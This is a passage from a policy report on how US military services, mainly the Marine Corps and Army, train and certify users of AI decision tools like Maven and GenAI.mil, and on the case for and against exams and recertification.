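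The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes other sections of the act that cover the tools themselves. Section 1533, for example, creates a team to set performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. Congress was still working on the 2027 act in mid-November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so the statutory duty could still expand.

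| Text | Who must act | Does it cover planning software? | Training | Test or access condition in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states, by political promise | Yes | Recommended for users and approvers | None |
| Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense) | US Defense Department | Not unless it is part of a weapon | Mandatory for weapon operators | None specified |
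| NSPM-11 (White House) | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Yes | Mandatory for "relevant personnel" | None |
| Section 1515 (U.S. Congress) | US defense secretary | Only its cybersecurity risks | Mandatory for all personnel | None |

### CSET's exams and RAND's certificates

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from CSET, goes further than any of these texts. It recommends thorough training for everyone who operates an AI decision tool. It also recommends that people involved in lethal operations take exams for an official qualification, which would vary by role. An analyst who confirms detections would presumably be asked different questions from an officer who chooses which unit will strike. A planner who uses the tool only to schedule fuel convoys would need training but no exam.

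The report's account of how these tools fail could serve as a syllabus. It distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A tool can calculate how far a rocket will fly, but it can't remove the uncertainty about what an enemy commander will do, partly because there is little data about real wars. That data may also be skewed by where the sensors were or by enemy deception. A student who understood this would trust the rocket's predicted range more than the enemy's predicted next move, even if the software displayed both with the same confidence.

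CSET also wants whole units to be certified regularly, because some errors come from the organisation. A headquarters that finds the tool easy to use may start rushing decisions or assign too few people to check them, and examining one analyst would not reveal this. Units would share performance figures with data scientists and testers, who could check whether the tool still worked as intended.

Each unit would have a responsible-AI officer to teach colleagues, pass on new information about the tool and report accidents to a higher authority. The officer would also record the software's flaws and users' mistakes. The role is modelled on the safety programmes that the services already run for other mishaps. Such records could show what went wrong and how often, which the public figures on Maven do not, but only if people reported near misses as well as disasters and someone also counted the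 recommendations that turned out well.

Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, summarizes an August 2026 report in which the research institute RAND argues that AI skills matter in the US Air Force well beyond the technical specialists. RAND wants the Air Force to treat these skills as part of readiness, meaning whether its people are prepared to do their wartime jobs. It recommends "just-in-time" training, which people take shortly before they need it, and "stackable" certificates, which build skills over a career and would help modernise existing military education.

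The two proposals address different problems. Stackable certificates would give the Air Force more people who understand AI, and officers could carry that knowledge between jobs. CSET's qualification would show a commander whether an officer is ready to use a particular tool in a particular role. An officer with three RAND-style certificates might still not know where Maven's fuel figures come from. Training shortly before an assignment would help with that and give people less time to forget it.

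### The case for mandatory certification

One argument for certification is that developers and researchers already know many of the ways AI decision tools fail, so a service should make sure that users can recognise these failures before their decisions affect anyone's life.

The evidence for the failures is fairly good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This finding supports planting errors in the training, because a student who practises for a week on a tool that is never wrong may come to trust it more.

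Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue", but the review's finding doesn't establish that. It shows that over-reliance depends on how the tool behaves, and leaves open whether a course can reduce it, how long the effect would last and whether an exam would add anything.

Supporters of certification also cite accountability. NSPM-11 holds commanders at every level responsible for the lawful use of AI, and the Declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command. A commander who receives a target list can't repeat every check behind it. A record that the analysts had passed a relevant test would give the commander some reason to rely on their work, and it would give investigators something to examine after an accident. This is a sensible argument about how organisations should work, but it is not evidence that certified staffs make fewer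 mistakes.

The third argument is for a common standard. Maven's users are spread over many commands, and officers change jobs every few years. If each headquarters designs its own course, a commander can't know what a newly arrived officer's certificate means. A shared test would solve this if it tested something useful, but a bad one would leave the same gap in every unit's training.

### Delay

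The most obvious drawback of required training is the time it takes. If all 100,000 Maven users had to spend half a day on a course and an exam, it would take 50,000 working days, or about 200 years of one person's work at 250 days a year. If the services repeated it whenever the underlying model changed, and that happened twice a year, it would take 400 years of work annually. The hours would come from people who may be busy with a war, and a unit short of certified analysts might have to wait for targets while its own troops were under fire.

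CSET's proposal reduces this workload by limiting exams to lethal operations. If one user in ten did such work, each round would take about 20 years of work instead of 200. The one-in-ten share is hypothetical, but the total depends heavily on which work a service counts as part of lethal operations. That is hard to decide, because a summary written for a routine briefing may later help another officer choose a target.

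The Pentagon has faced a similar conflict over weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials may grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. But under the order, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires training. The order does not cover planning software, but a service could adapt interim approvals to it. A new Maven user could have a provisional account for low-risk work until passing the exam, with a qualified colleague approving anything that led to a strike.

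No one knows how much harm either choice would do. Advocates of speed can point to drones and missiles that arrive before certification paperwork is complete, and Gallego can point to the danger of using systems before people understand them. Neither argument includes an estimate of how many strikes a certification rule would have prevented, or how many attacks would have succeeded while analysts waited to take an exam.

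### Box-ticking

Critics can also argue that mandatory training tends to become a formality. A service that must certify everyone by a deadline has good reason to choose a short online course that nobody fails. The US Marine Corps has already made a short course on AI mandatory. The Patriot certificate, which rewarded smooth drills, is some historical evidence for this objection, although it comes from only one weapon system.

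A test that relies on planted errors can't measure whether an officer chooses well between two sound plans, which limits the usual proposal to design better tests. CSET's unit certification would partly address this, because assessors could watch a staff work through a whole exercise and see whether anyone checks the source documents. The assessors would need time, their own expertise, and permission to fail a unit that its commander wanted to deploy.

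Rules can also govern how people handle AI output, whether or not they hold a certificate. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction for the department's programmers that took effect on 8 September 2026. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-made change to a safety-critical function. Developers also record which models and versions they used.

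A planning staff could adopt an equivalent rule, under which no sentence from a language model goes on a briefing slide until someone has traced it to a report. Without such a rule, even a well-trained officer might skip this step when tired. But tracing every sentence takes time, and a staff can't test its plan by fighting the battle first, the way code reviewers can also run a program to see whether it works.

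### Blame

The last objection is that certification shifts blame from the designers and commanders to the operator. After an accident, the institution can produce a signed certificate and conclude that the operator knew the tool's limits and ignored them. An Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot director for the F/A-18 shootdown, but the director had been working with a confusing arrangement of modes, which a certificate would not have made clearer.

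Some researchers put most of the responsibility on people. Kahn and colleagues argue that critics often blame the software for what is really human error, unless standing procedures tell operators to follow the algorithm without thinking. But human error can be hard to separate from the effects of procedures. A headquarters that expects a decision every 72 seconds leaves people little time to think, even if its procedures never tell them to follow the algorithm blindly.

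CSET's proposed incident records are a possible remedy, since they would list system flaws alongside user mistakes. If an investigator found the same error in ten units, all with certified operators, there would be good reason to examine the software. The records would depend heavily on the responsible-AI officer, who might have to report a mistake by the commander who writes that officer's evaluation. Under the proposal, the officer would report to a higher authority, which may help.

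A service could also protect operators by attaching some authority to the certificate. A certified analyst might have the right to hold a recommendation until someone had confirmed the age of the map, without penalty if the map turned out to be current. Without that right, the analyst would be responsible for a check they weren't free to make.

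## The US Marine Corps: a 45-minute course and accounts for every command

The US Marine Corps has ordered every Marine to take one short AI course and has separately opened Maven to personnel across its commands. None of its public messages connects the two, so a Marine can apparently get a Maven account without taking this course or any other. The Corps requires much more training for small drones. A Marine normally needs about 100 hours of classes and simulator practice to qualify on even an unarmed one.

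### The Basic AI Course

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), issued on 8 May, requires all active-duty and reserve Marines, officers and enlisted, to finish the Basic AI Course by 31 December 2026. Lieutenant General Benjamin Watson, who runs the Corps' training and education, authorised the order. People who join later have 12 months from the end of their entry-level training. Marines take the course only once. Civilian employees don't have to take it, though the Corps strongly encourages them to.

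The course is online, takes about 45 minutes and works on a phone. It introduces the main concepts of AI and shows how Marines can use it, especially to support decisions. Major Hector Infante, a spokesman for the training command, said it also covers "responsible use considerations" (Marine Corps Times, *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end*, 2026). Infante told Task & Purpose that the course includes interviews in which Marine experts and AI practitioners answer questions about policy and operational use, but the outlet could not immediately find out what the interviewees say.

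The course also includes some practical exercises and links to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, which opens only on a computer that reads military identity cards. Students on their own phones or laptops do the exercises with a commercial chatbot instead, so they may practise on a different product from the one they use at work.

The Corps says the course aims to build awareness rather than technical expertise, so this report classes it as an awareness course. It does not teach Maven. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the course explains automation bias, because "responsible use" could mean checking for false statements, keeping secrets out of a chatbot, or both.

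Under the order, Marines should leave the course with an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" and so increase their operational tempo, the speed at which a unit acts. This goal concerns attitude and amount of use. It would help Marines who avoid good tools out of habit, but an analyst who already accepts every detection does not need more motivation. "Risk-informed" leaves room for caution but does not specify what a cautious user should do.

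Even a 45-minute course could include some practice in calibrated reliance. A student could spend three minutes on each of ten short AI summaries, some accurate and some not, comparing it with its source paragraph. That would leave 15 minutes for explanation. The Corps has published nothing that shows whether the practical work includes an exercise like this.

### Records, deadlines and higher courses

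When a Marine finishes the course, the Corps' personnel system adds it to the Marine's basic training record, where the unit can see it. The order mentions no exam or pass mark.

The order sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Semper Admin Portal's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)*, part of a private reference site with no official standing, says that Marines who miss it must still complete the course and that their command may counsel them. That is plausible for any mandatory training, but it does not come from the order. The course is mandatory, but the published order does not require a test or make access to software conditional on completing it.

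The Corps does not appear to have released completion figures.

Intermediate and advanced courses are due in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The order does not specify their length or who must take them. According to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops*, the Corps' 2025 AI implementation plan set the goal of an "AI competent workforce". Competence is a higher standard than awareness, so meeting that goal would depend on the later courses.

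Marines who want more training can already find it. Semper Admin Portal's *AI and Data Management Training* summarises a September 2026 catalogue that ranges from self-paced online lessons to degrees at the Naval Postgraduate School, and also mentions the school's five-month AI fellowship. An interested officer could learn a great deal from these, but they are voluntary, and the Marines who most need a lesson about over-reliance may not sign up.

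### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first commercial model. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil joined it on 31 August 2026. The portal handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Users can upload documents and ask questions about them. It becomes an AI decision tool when, for example, a logistics officer uploads supply reports, asks which unit will run short of fuel first, and sends a convoy based on the answer.

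Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* reported in July 2026 that 1.5 million people had ever used it. By late September, the Pentagon's top AI official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If both figures are right, at least half a million people started using it in about ten weeks.

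In January 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) authorised all Marines, civilians and contractors to use GenAI.mil immediately on government equipment, without requiring a course first. It bans classified, health and personally identifiable information from the portal. For training, it directs users to a self-help page. Edwards (2026) reports in *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* that the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, then told all its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April.

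The Basic AI Course became available about three and a half months after GenAI.mil, and a Marine who waits until the December deadline could use the tool for eleven months before taking the course.

The January message makes all users, trained or not, responsible for critically evaluating and verifying any output before they use it officially. But it does not explain what counts as verification. One officer might reread a summary for anything odd while another opens every source document, and both could believe they had complied. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* reported that some early users were wary of the portal because it lacked clear guidelines and because language models tend to produce false information.

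Major Christopher Clark, the Corps' AI lead, wants training to reach these hesitant users. "Training is really the key," he said in July, according to MeriTalk. He was talking about adoption, which he wants to encourage by answering people's questions, making them comfortable and showing them uses in their own jobs. That approach is sensible for someone who refuses to let a chatbot format a memo. But people can become more comfortable without improving their judgement, and Clark also described Marines who "just jump in", who might benefit more from seeing the model make up a report.

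Google teaches some of the available courses, including live sessions on AI basics and on building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Google knows its product well but benefits when people use it more, so the Corps should add its own examples of failure.

Light training can be reasonable for routine paperwork, where a mistake usually does little harm. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, argued at the same event as Clark that GenAI.mil had succeeded because the department concentrated on paperwork rather than on combat decisions. But the January message does not restrict the portal to paperwork, and the officer planning the fuel convoy uses the same portal as a colleague writing a leave policy.

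### Maven accounts

The Corps adopted Maven in response to an urgent request from I Marine Expeditionary Force, one of its three largest combat formations. A limited number of people in each formation had been trying it out. In August 2025 the Corps bought a licence for unlimited access. It announced the purchase the next month in *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025). The licence offered an account to everyone in the listed commands who could already log in to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. The list ranged from infantry divisions to the training command, but left the reserves for later.

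A Marine who wants an account first registers with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the intelligence agency that helped develop Maven, and then requests access through Maven's login page. Someone reviews the request by hand. Applicants who are refused, or who hear nothing within two working days, contact a support representative. The message includes neither the review criteria nor a request for proof of training.

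The main Maven training hub is inside Maven, so users can open it only once they have an account. Anyone on the secret network can view some material without one, including short videos and an introduction for people who work with satellite images and maps. Units can also arrange lessons with their support representatives, send people to the agency's headquarters in Virginia, or ask for a visiting team from the agency or Palantir. The Corps expected heavy demand for this training and planned to decide centrally who would get it first, so a unit could have accounts for all its staff while still waiting for an instructor.

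In October 2026 the Corps announced a wider Maven licence, effective from the first of that month, that covers all commands, including the reserves, and extends beyond the secret network. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous source who said the Corps would have "unfettered access" to the unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. However, individual Marines can have accounts only on networks they already have permission to use. According to Terrill, about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit, so the licence probably covers many more people than currently use the system.

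### Is training a condition of a Maven account?

The public texts mention no requirement to complete training before getting an account. The 2025 message describes how to get an account and where to find training, but does not make either depend on the other. Terrill says the Corps has put training materials on Intelink, a secure government website, but neither he nor Vincent reports that anyone must complete them.

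The public texts are incomplete, however. The Corps promised an implementation plan for Maven in 2025 and said in its October 2026 message that an updated version would follow separately, but neither plan appears to be public. Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms* says the access instructions for Maven and GenAI.mil are in a manual on an internal Marine Corps site. Any of these documents could include a training requirement, and individual commands could add their own.

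A general requirement to train before getting an account still looks unlikely, because the private site's summary of the September 2026 training catalogue tells Marines to get access to Maven before training. The Corps could require training immediately after an account opens, before the user can reach certain functions, but no public text describes this.

Withholding accounts would also be harder now than in 2025. Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Announces Full Transition to ODIN Reporting System* (2026) reports that the Corps made an application inside Maven its official platform for operational reporting from 7 July 2026. If every user had to pass a targeting exam, that could include Marines who only file a unit's daily report. CSET's proposal to limit exams to people involved in lethal operations would avoid this, provided the Corps could separate the reporting functions from the targeting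 ones.

### Certificates for small drones

The Corps' December 2025 rules for small drones, *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, are much more detailed. They set up six trial courses, and the Corps was still testing their content and length.

| Course | Needed beforehand | Classroom and field hours | What the certificate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drone operator | Online module and 20 simulator hours | 80 | Flying without weapons |
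| Attack drone operator | Basic operator certificate | 120 | Using lethal drones |
| Payload specialist | None | 40 | Arming drones |
| Attack drone leader | Rank of sergeant or above | 16 | Planning the use of attack drones |
| Attack drone instructor | Attack operator and payload certificates, 100 simulator hours, 25 flight hours | 80 | Teaching and certifying operators and leaders |
| Payload specialist instructor | Payload certificate | Not yet set | Teaching and certifying payload specialists |

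Two more certificates, for people who train the instructors, bring the total to eight. A basic operator must spend at least ten of the simulator hours wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Including the 80 hours of instruction, the basic operator's training takes 100 hours, about 133 times as long as the Basic AI Course. An attack operator needs another 120 hours.

These certificates authorise Marines to operate commercial drones that the Corps buys outside its established programmes, and units must check that their people have the required training when they book a range. Most students earn a certificate by completing a course under a certified instructor, but regional training centres can also certify Marines against a performance checklist, and experienced Marines can ask for a certificate without taking the course. The rules do not describe a final exam. Units keep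 simulator hours in individual files because the Corps has no central system for recording them.

The Corps planned to replace the pilot courses with formal ones by July 2026, so the hours may have changed since.

### What could justify the difference

There are good reasons for drone operators to train longer than Maven users and get more hands-on practice. Flying through goggles is a physical skill that people learn by repetition, and a student who mishandles a warhead can kill everyone nearby. Drone training is also easier to assess, because an instructor can see whether the drone crashed or missed.

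The Corps wants every Marine to know something about AI, but only some will fly drones, so it would be unfair to judge a 45-minute introduction as an operator course. A drone certificate is better compared with a Maven account, since both let someone use a particular system.

The time a longer course would take is a weaker argument against it than it first seems. An 80-hour course for all 5,500 of August's Maven users would take 55,000 working days, but a two-day course would take 11,000.

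Danger to others does not justify the difference in training. The basic drone certificate covers unarmed flights, where the worst likely accident is a crash, while a Maven user can help choose the building that an artillery unit hits. The person who approves the strike may catch a mistake, but drone operators also work under commanders.

Urgency does not explain the difference between the AI and drone training either. The Corps was receiving attack drones quickly when it wrote the drone rules, and the Pentagon planned to buy over a billion dollars' worth across the services in two and a half years. The Corps responded by creating courses and certifying instructors. It may have accepted some delay as a result, but it has not published how long Marines wait for a place in a course.

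The attack drone leader course is the hardest part of the drone rules to reconcile with the Corps's approach to Maven. According to its published description, students learn to fit attack drones into a plan for supporting fire, assess threats and coordinate with other units. The description includes no flying or explosives. Some Maven users do very similar staff work with a ranked list of weapons. So the Corps already requires a certificate for planners who work with attack drones.

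The difference most likely has an institutional explanation, though this does not justify it. Drones came under existing rules for aircraft, explosives and firing ranges, and a range officer can turn away an unqualified operator. Maven arrived as a software licence, and the Corps handled it much as an office handles a new program, with accounts, videos and a support contact.

A two-day Maven course modelled on the one for drone leaders might mix outdated maps and wrong labels with correct ones. Whether it would reduce mistakes is unknown. The drone rules give no accident or hit rates to show what certification has achieved, and the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were certified. If Maven instructors are still scarce, some units will have to wait for the course anyway, so the Corps could test its effect at little expense. It could draw lots to decide which units train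 first, give every unit the same set of right and wrong recommendations, and compare the trained units with those still waiting.

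## The US Army: courses for Maven users and builders, and a staff college elective

The US Army teaches Maven in hands-on courses. Builders, the soldiers and civilians who make new displays and programs inside the system, get 40 hours of instruction at the basic level, while people who will only use Maven get six. The Army does not appear to require everyone with a Maven account to take either course, or to make people pass a test before giving them an account.

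Two institutions at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, provide much of the Army's training in AI decision tools. The Mission Command Center of Excellence, which develops training for Army headquarters, runs the Maven courses. The Command and General Staff College, a school for mid-career officers, offers an elective on AI.

### Six hours for operators

In March 2026 the Army announced plans for an eight-hour Maven operator course. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, an official article, reported that senior instructors were to develop it as a standard, hands-on course. Mike Clowser, who led the centre's plan for Maven training, said units were getting the system so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible. The Army intended to combine this course with its other Maven teaching in a single training plan once it formally adopted the system.

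By June the operator course lasted six hours. *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's news service, lists it between a classified two-hour overview for senior leaders and the 40-hour builder course. The materials also include a manual with 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot that answers questions using standard procedures. The six-hour course is probably the finished version of the eight-hour one, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

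In early June, a team from the centre taught the operator and builder courses to twelve soldiers of the 166th Regional Support Group in Puerto Rico, who were preparing to deploy. The operator lessons focused on Gaia, Maven's mapping application, and adding layers of data to a map. The unit was replacing an older system that displayed fixed friendly and enemy positions. Some of the marks on the new map come from Maven's own detections, and the article describes no practice with false detections.

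### Forty hours for builders

The builder course began in the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Drum, New York, which wanted more people who could make their own data tools. *Building the Builders* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that the division trained 33 soldiers and civilians in the first class and has since trained more than 75 builders. The centre at Fort Leavenworth adopted the course and ran its first pilot on 4–8 May 2026.

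Instructors from 11 Army training centres attended the pilot, including some from Europe, Korea and Alaska, according to DVIDS (2026). Carmichael quotes an officer who counted only six centres. Many of the students would go on to teach the lessons at their own centres, so a topic left out of the pilot could be missing from many later classes.

The Army calls the method "low code/no code" because students assemble software from ready-made parts and write little or no code. They learn three Maven applications. Suppose a student wants a page that shows which battalions are short of fuel. Pipeline Builder brings in the fuel reports and puts them into a common format. In Ontology Manager, the student defines what the data describe, for example that each row is a battalion and that each battalion belongs to a brigade. Workshop then turns the result into a page of tables and filters for the commander.

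This work probably makes students better at checking output. Someone who has built the fuel page knows which reports feed it and how old they are. Building also creates new opportunities for error. If one report uses "2nd Battalion" and another uses "2 Bn", a step that keeps only matching names will drop that battalion from the page. The commander sees no warning about its fuel and may assume it has enough. That is an omission error, and it can happen without any mistake by an AI model.

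Unlike the builder, the commander probably doesn't know about the matching step. A course for builders therefore does little for the larger number of people who rely on their products, unless the builders explain the products' weak points. In Puerto Rico, instructors copied the departing unit's Maven products for the 166th, which put the new unit months ahead of schedule, according to the DVIDS article on the visit. The 166th also inherited any errors in those products. A soldier who had just finished the builder course could look for them, but only by tracing each page back to its data.

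Some student products affect dangerous decisions. Carmichael's list from the 10th Mountain Division includes a medical statistics tool, a drone tracker and a targeting dashboard connected to intelligence feeds. He writes that the tools immediately improved staff work, but gives no figures for time saved or mistakes made. Neither he nor DVIDS describes a review that a student's product must pass before a unit uses it.

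Jeffrey Chamberlain, a retired logistics officer who attended the pilot, wants to automate operations orders, the documents a headquarters uses to direct its units. He told DVIDS that he saw no reason why AI couldn't reproduce the expertise of more than 250 specialists, though he said he didn't yet know how to use the tools. His plan would free staff officers from tedious drafting, but it would also give them less practice at work they would need to understand to check a draft, much as Patriot crews got less practice at identifying aircraft themselves.

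DVIDS does not break down the 40 hours by topic. The published descriptions cover importing, transforming and displaying data, but do not mention a lesson on recognising failure or overriding the tool. Some of this may have come up during the exercises, so the time spent on it is unknown.

### Two weeks for advanced builders

The Army ran an advanced course from 13 to 24 July. EIN Presswire's *Advance Builder Course boosts Soldiers' data skills, strengthens operational readiness* (2026), a copy of an Army release, reports that students learned to build chat tools that answer questions about operational data in ordinary language. They also practised extracting text from raw documents and building planning tables that update as data change.

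Students thought the lessons on language models were the most useful part, because finding information took seconds instead of hours. That comparison leaves out the time spent checking answers. A chat tool of this kind usually searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The search can miss the right passage, or the model can misreport a passage it was given. Even if an officer spends ten minutes opening the source to rule out both faults, the tool may still save a lot of time.

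A builder can test for the two faults separately by writing, say, twenty questions with known answers, checking whether the search finds the right passage for each, and then comparing the model's answer with that passage. The release does not mention an exercise like this. It quotes Justin Fay, a data scientist at Fort Leavenworth, who wanted builders to use language models to "build, troubleshoot and innovate faster". Troubleshooting usually starts when a program stops working, but a chat tool can give a false answer while still running normally.

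### The staff college elective

The Command and General Staff College's AI Basics elective lasted 48 hours and finished in spring 2026 with 130 students, according to DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026). Nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. They included chaplains, medical officers and military police, as well as officers from allied countries.

Students in the elective first learn how developers build and train language models, how the models take in data, and what tokens are (the small pieces a model divides text into). Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, one of the two instructors, compared this part to learning how a rifle works. Students then use that knowledge to build AI agents for problems in their next units.

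The article points out that soldiers who study their rifles also learn what to do when one malfunctions. A mistake in a model's fluent answer is harder to notice than a jammed rifle. The first part of the elective could help, because students who understand that a model produces likely text have a reason to doubt a fluent answer. But to learn how often a particular model gets supply figures wrong, they would need to practice on examples with known answers. The article does not say whether they did.

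How easily an officer can check an agent's output also depends on what the agent does. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of Zambia built an agent called Vanguard to help soldiers understand military doctrine. Users can check its answers against the manual, but they could not check a prediction of an enemy commander's next move that way.

The instructors expect nearly three times as many officers to leave the college with these skills next year, and they plan to move some of the early lessons into the core curriculum. Stenson reported in March that the college also planned to teach Maven in its core course. Both changes would reach officers who wouldn't choose an AI elective, including some who distrust the tools and some who have never thought about the tools' faults.

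| Course | Students | Length | Main content | Published form of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leader overview | Senior leaders | 2 hours | Overview of Maven, classified | None |
| Basic operator | Maven users | 6 hours | Maps and data layers | None |
| Basic builder | Instructors and unit staff | 40 hours | Preparing data, building applications | Practical exercise, no stated pass mark |
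| Advanced builder | Soldiers and Army civilians | 2 weeks | Language-model tools, document processing, automated planning tables | Daily reviews, no stated pass mark |
| AI Basics elective | Staff college students | 48 hours | How language models work, building agents | A finished agent, no stated pass mark |

### Can a student fail?

The Army has not published a failure rate for any of these courses. The basic builder course ended in a "capstone practical exercise", according to a photo caption in Stenson's *MCCoE pilots C2 Builder's Course* (2026). The caption does not cover how instructors marked the exercise or what happened to a student who did badly. In the advanced course, instructors held daily reviews and concluded that students were absorbing the material well.

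According to one of the instructors, all 130 students in the elective met its overall objective because they all became "Soldier Developers". Most of them may well have deserved to pass, since they had chosen the subject and had 48 hours to learn it. But the standard was about building, so a student could meet it with an agent that answered smoothly but was wrong one time in ten.

DVIDS reported in May that graduates of a future version of the advanced course would receive an Additional Skill Identifier, a code in a soldier's personnel record that marks a special skill. The July release does not mention the code. If the Army does award it, a commander could use it to find someone who can build a planning tool, but not to tell whether an analyst can spot a mislabelled truck.

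An unofficial draft from March 2026 illustrates how tested access to Maven might work. It appears on an unverified website under the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), and no official source appears to confirm it, so it is not evidence of that command's policy. Under the *Course Syllabus* (USAREUR-AF, 2026), users would take a one-day course that ends in six practical tasks. They would have to pass five, and a mistake with filters, exports or classification markings would fail them automatically. Under the accompanying *Policy Letter* (2026), people would need a pass to use the working version of Maven and longer courses before they could build anything. Under the *Course Administrative Data* (2026), those who fail would get at least two hours of extra training and a new test with a different scenario. But the one-day course spends only 45 minutes on the AI interface, and its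 test does not measure calibrated reliance, since according to the syllabus it covers "interface use, not trusting the AI output". Lessons on detecting false output come mainly in a course for AI engineers, which students reach after 88 hours of earlier courses, according to the *Program of Instruction* (2026).

### What a certificate is worth after the model changes

In March 2026 the Pentagon planned to remove Claude, the language model inside Maven, from its classified networks within six months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a direct effect on Maven because of the prompts and workflows in the system. Both accounts could be right. Engineers may be able to install a new model in a day, but instructions written and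 adjusted for the old model give different results with the new one.

Users may not see much change. A colonel said the Marine Corps would use Maven without Claude, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, expected the company's products to work with other language models in future. Two officers could therefore hold the same Maven certificate after practising on models with different faults.

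Some of what they learned would still be useful after a new model arrives, such as where the fuel reports come from and what the law requires before a strike. Their skill with the menus would also still be useful, though it may not be if the interface changes. Their knowledge of the kinds of mistakes the model tends to make is most likely to become outdated, because those depend on the model itself.

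In an invented example, an officer has learned to check dates in AI summaries and catches 80% of false dates but only 20% of false locations. The old model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are dates and 20 are locations. The officer catches 64 false dates and 4 false locations, and misses 32 errors. The new model also makes 100 errors in the same amount of text, but 20 are dates and 80 are locations. The officer now catches 16 of each and misses 68 errors, even though the model is as accurate as before and the officer is just as careful.

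A more accurate model might not solve this. If it made only 50 errors in the same proportions, the officer would catch 16 and miss 34, slightly more than with the old model. The staff would also have good reason to trust the new model more, which might make the officer less careful.

An interface change can be dangerous even when the model stays the same. If an update made the "approve" button send a fire order instead of saving the target for review, an operator with a valid certificate could repeat the Patriot director's mistake with "ready".

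### What recertification would have to test

A useful retest would use fresh output from the new model on the kind of work the operator does. Like any test of calibrated reliance, it would mix right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones would have to include the new model's typical errors. Reusing old test questions with the old mistakes would reward the officer who checks dates. Operators would also have to explain what each important control now does, and show that they can reject a recommendation and finish the task without the tool.

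Builders would need a different test. The builder of an existing chat tool could run a saved set of questions through it with the new model and compare the answers with the known correct ones before anyone relied on it. This mainly tests the tool, but it also reveals a gap in training if the builder has no saved questions or can't explain why an answer changed. The test is harder to carry out if the builder has moved to another unit.

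The retest also has to be long enough to tell good operators from weak ones. Suppose it contains ten wrong outputs and operators must catch seven. If each catch is independent, an operator who normally catches 60% of errors would pass 38% of the time, and one who normally catches 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 40 wrong outputs and a pass mark of 28, the weaker operator's chance of passing falls to about 13% and the stronger operator's chance of failing to about 4%. Adding 40 correct outputs and allowing two minutes for each of the 80 would make the test last two hours and 40 minutes, almost half the length of the Army's operator course.

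In February 2026 the Army reduced its cybersecurity awareness and privacy training from once a year to once every five years to give people more time for their main work, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The change does not apply to Maven courses, but it suggests that a proposal for frequent retests would meet resistance.

The Army could retest operators when the software changes, which would suit AI tools better than a fixed interval. A five-year certificate could outlast several models, and a yearly test might fall a week before a new model arrived. Testers would run a standard set of tasks on each new version and compare its errors with the previous version's. If only the number of errors had changed, a short notice with the new accuracy figure might be enough. If the new version made different kinds of mistakes, or an important button did something new, operators who used the affected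 function would retake the test.

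## Planning wargames with AI at Fort Leavenworth and Stavanger

A planning wargame lets a staff try out a course of action before anyone carries it out. In November 2025, the US Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth and NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, both tried language models as adjudicators. The American students first had two hours of instruction, which included how to override the model. Neither institution reports a test that players had to pass before using the tool, and neither compared trained users with untrained ones.

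### Two hours of training

The college held its game on 12 November, some months before it offered the 48-hour AI elective. Two groups of 16 student officers, some from allied countries, played the headquarters of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. They had to break through an enemy's missile defences and reopen the sea routes. They had spent three days planning before the game. The fullest account is Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, which two instructors and four students wrote about their own exercise.

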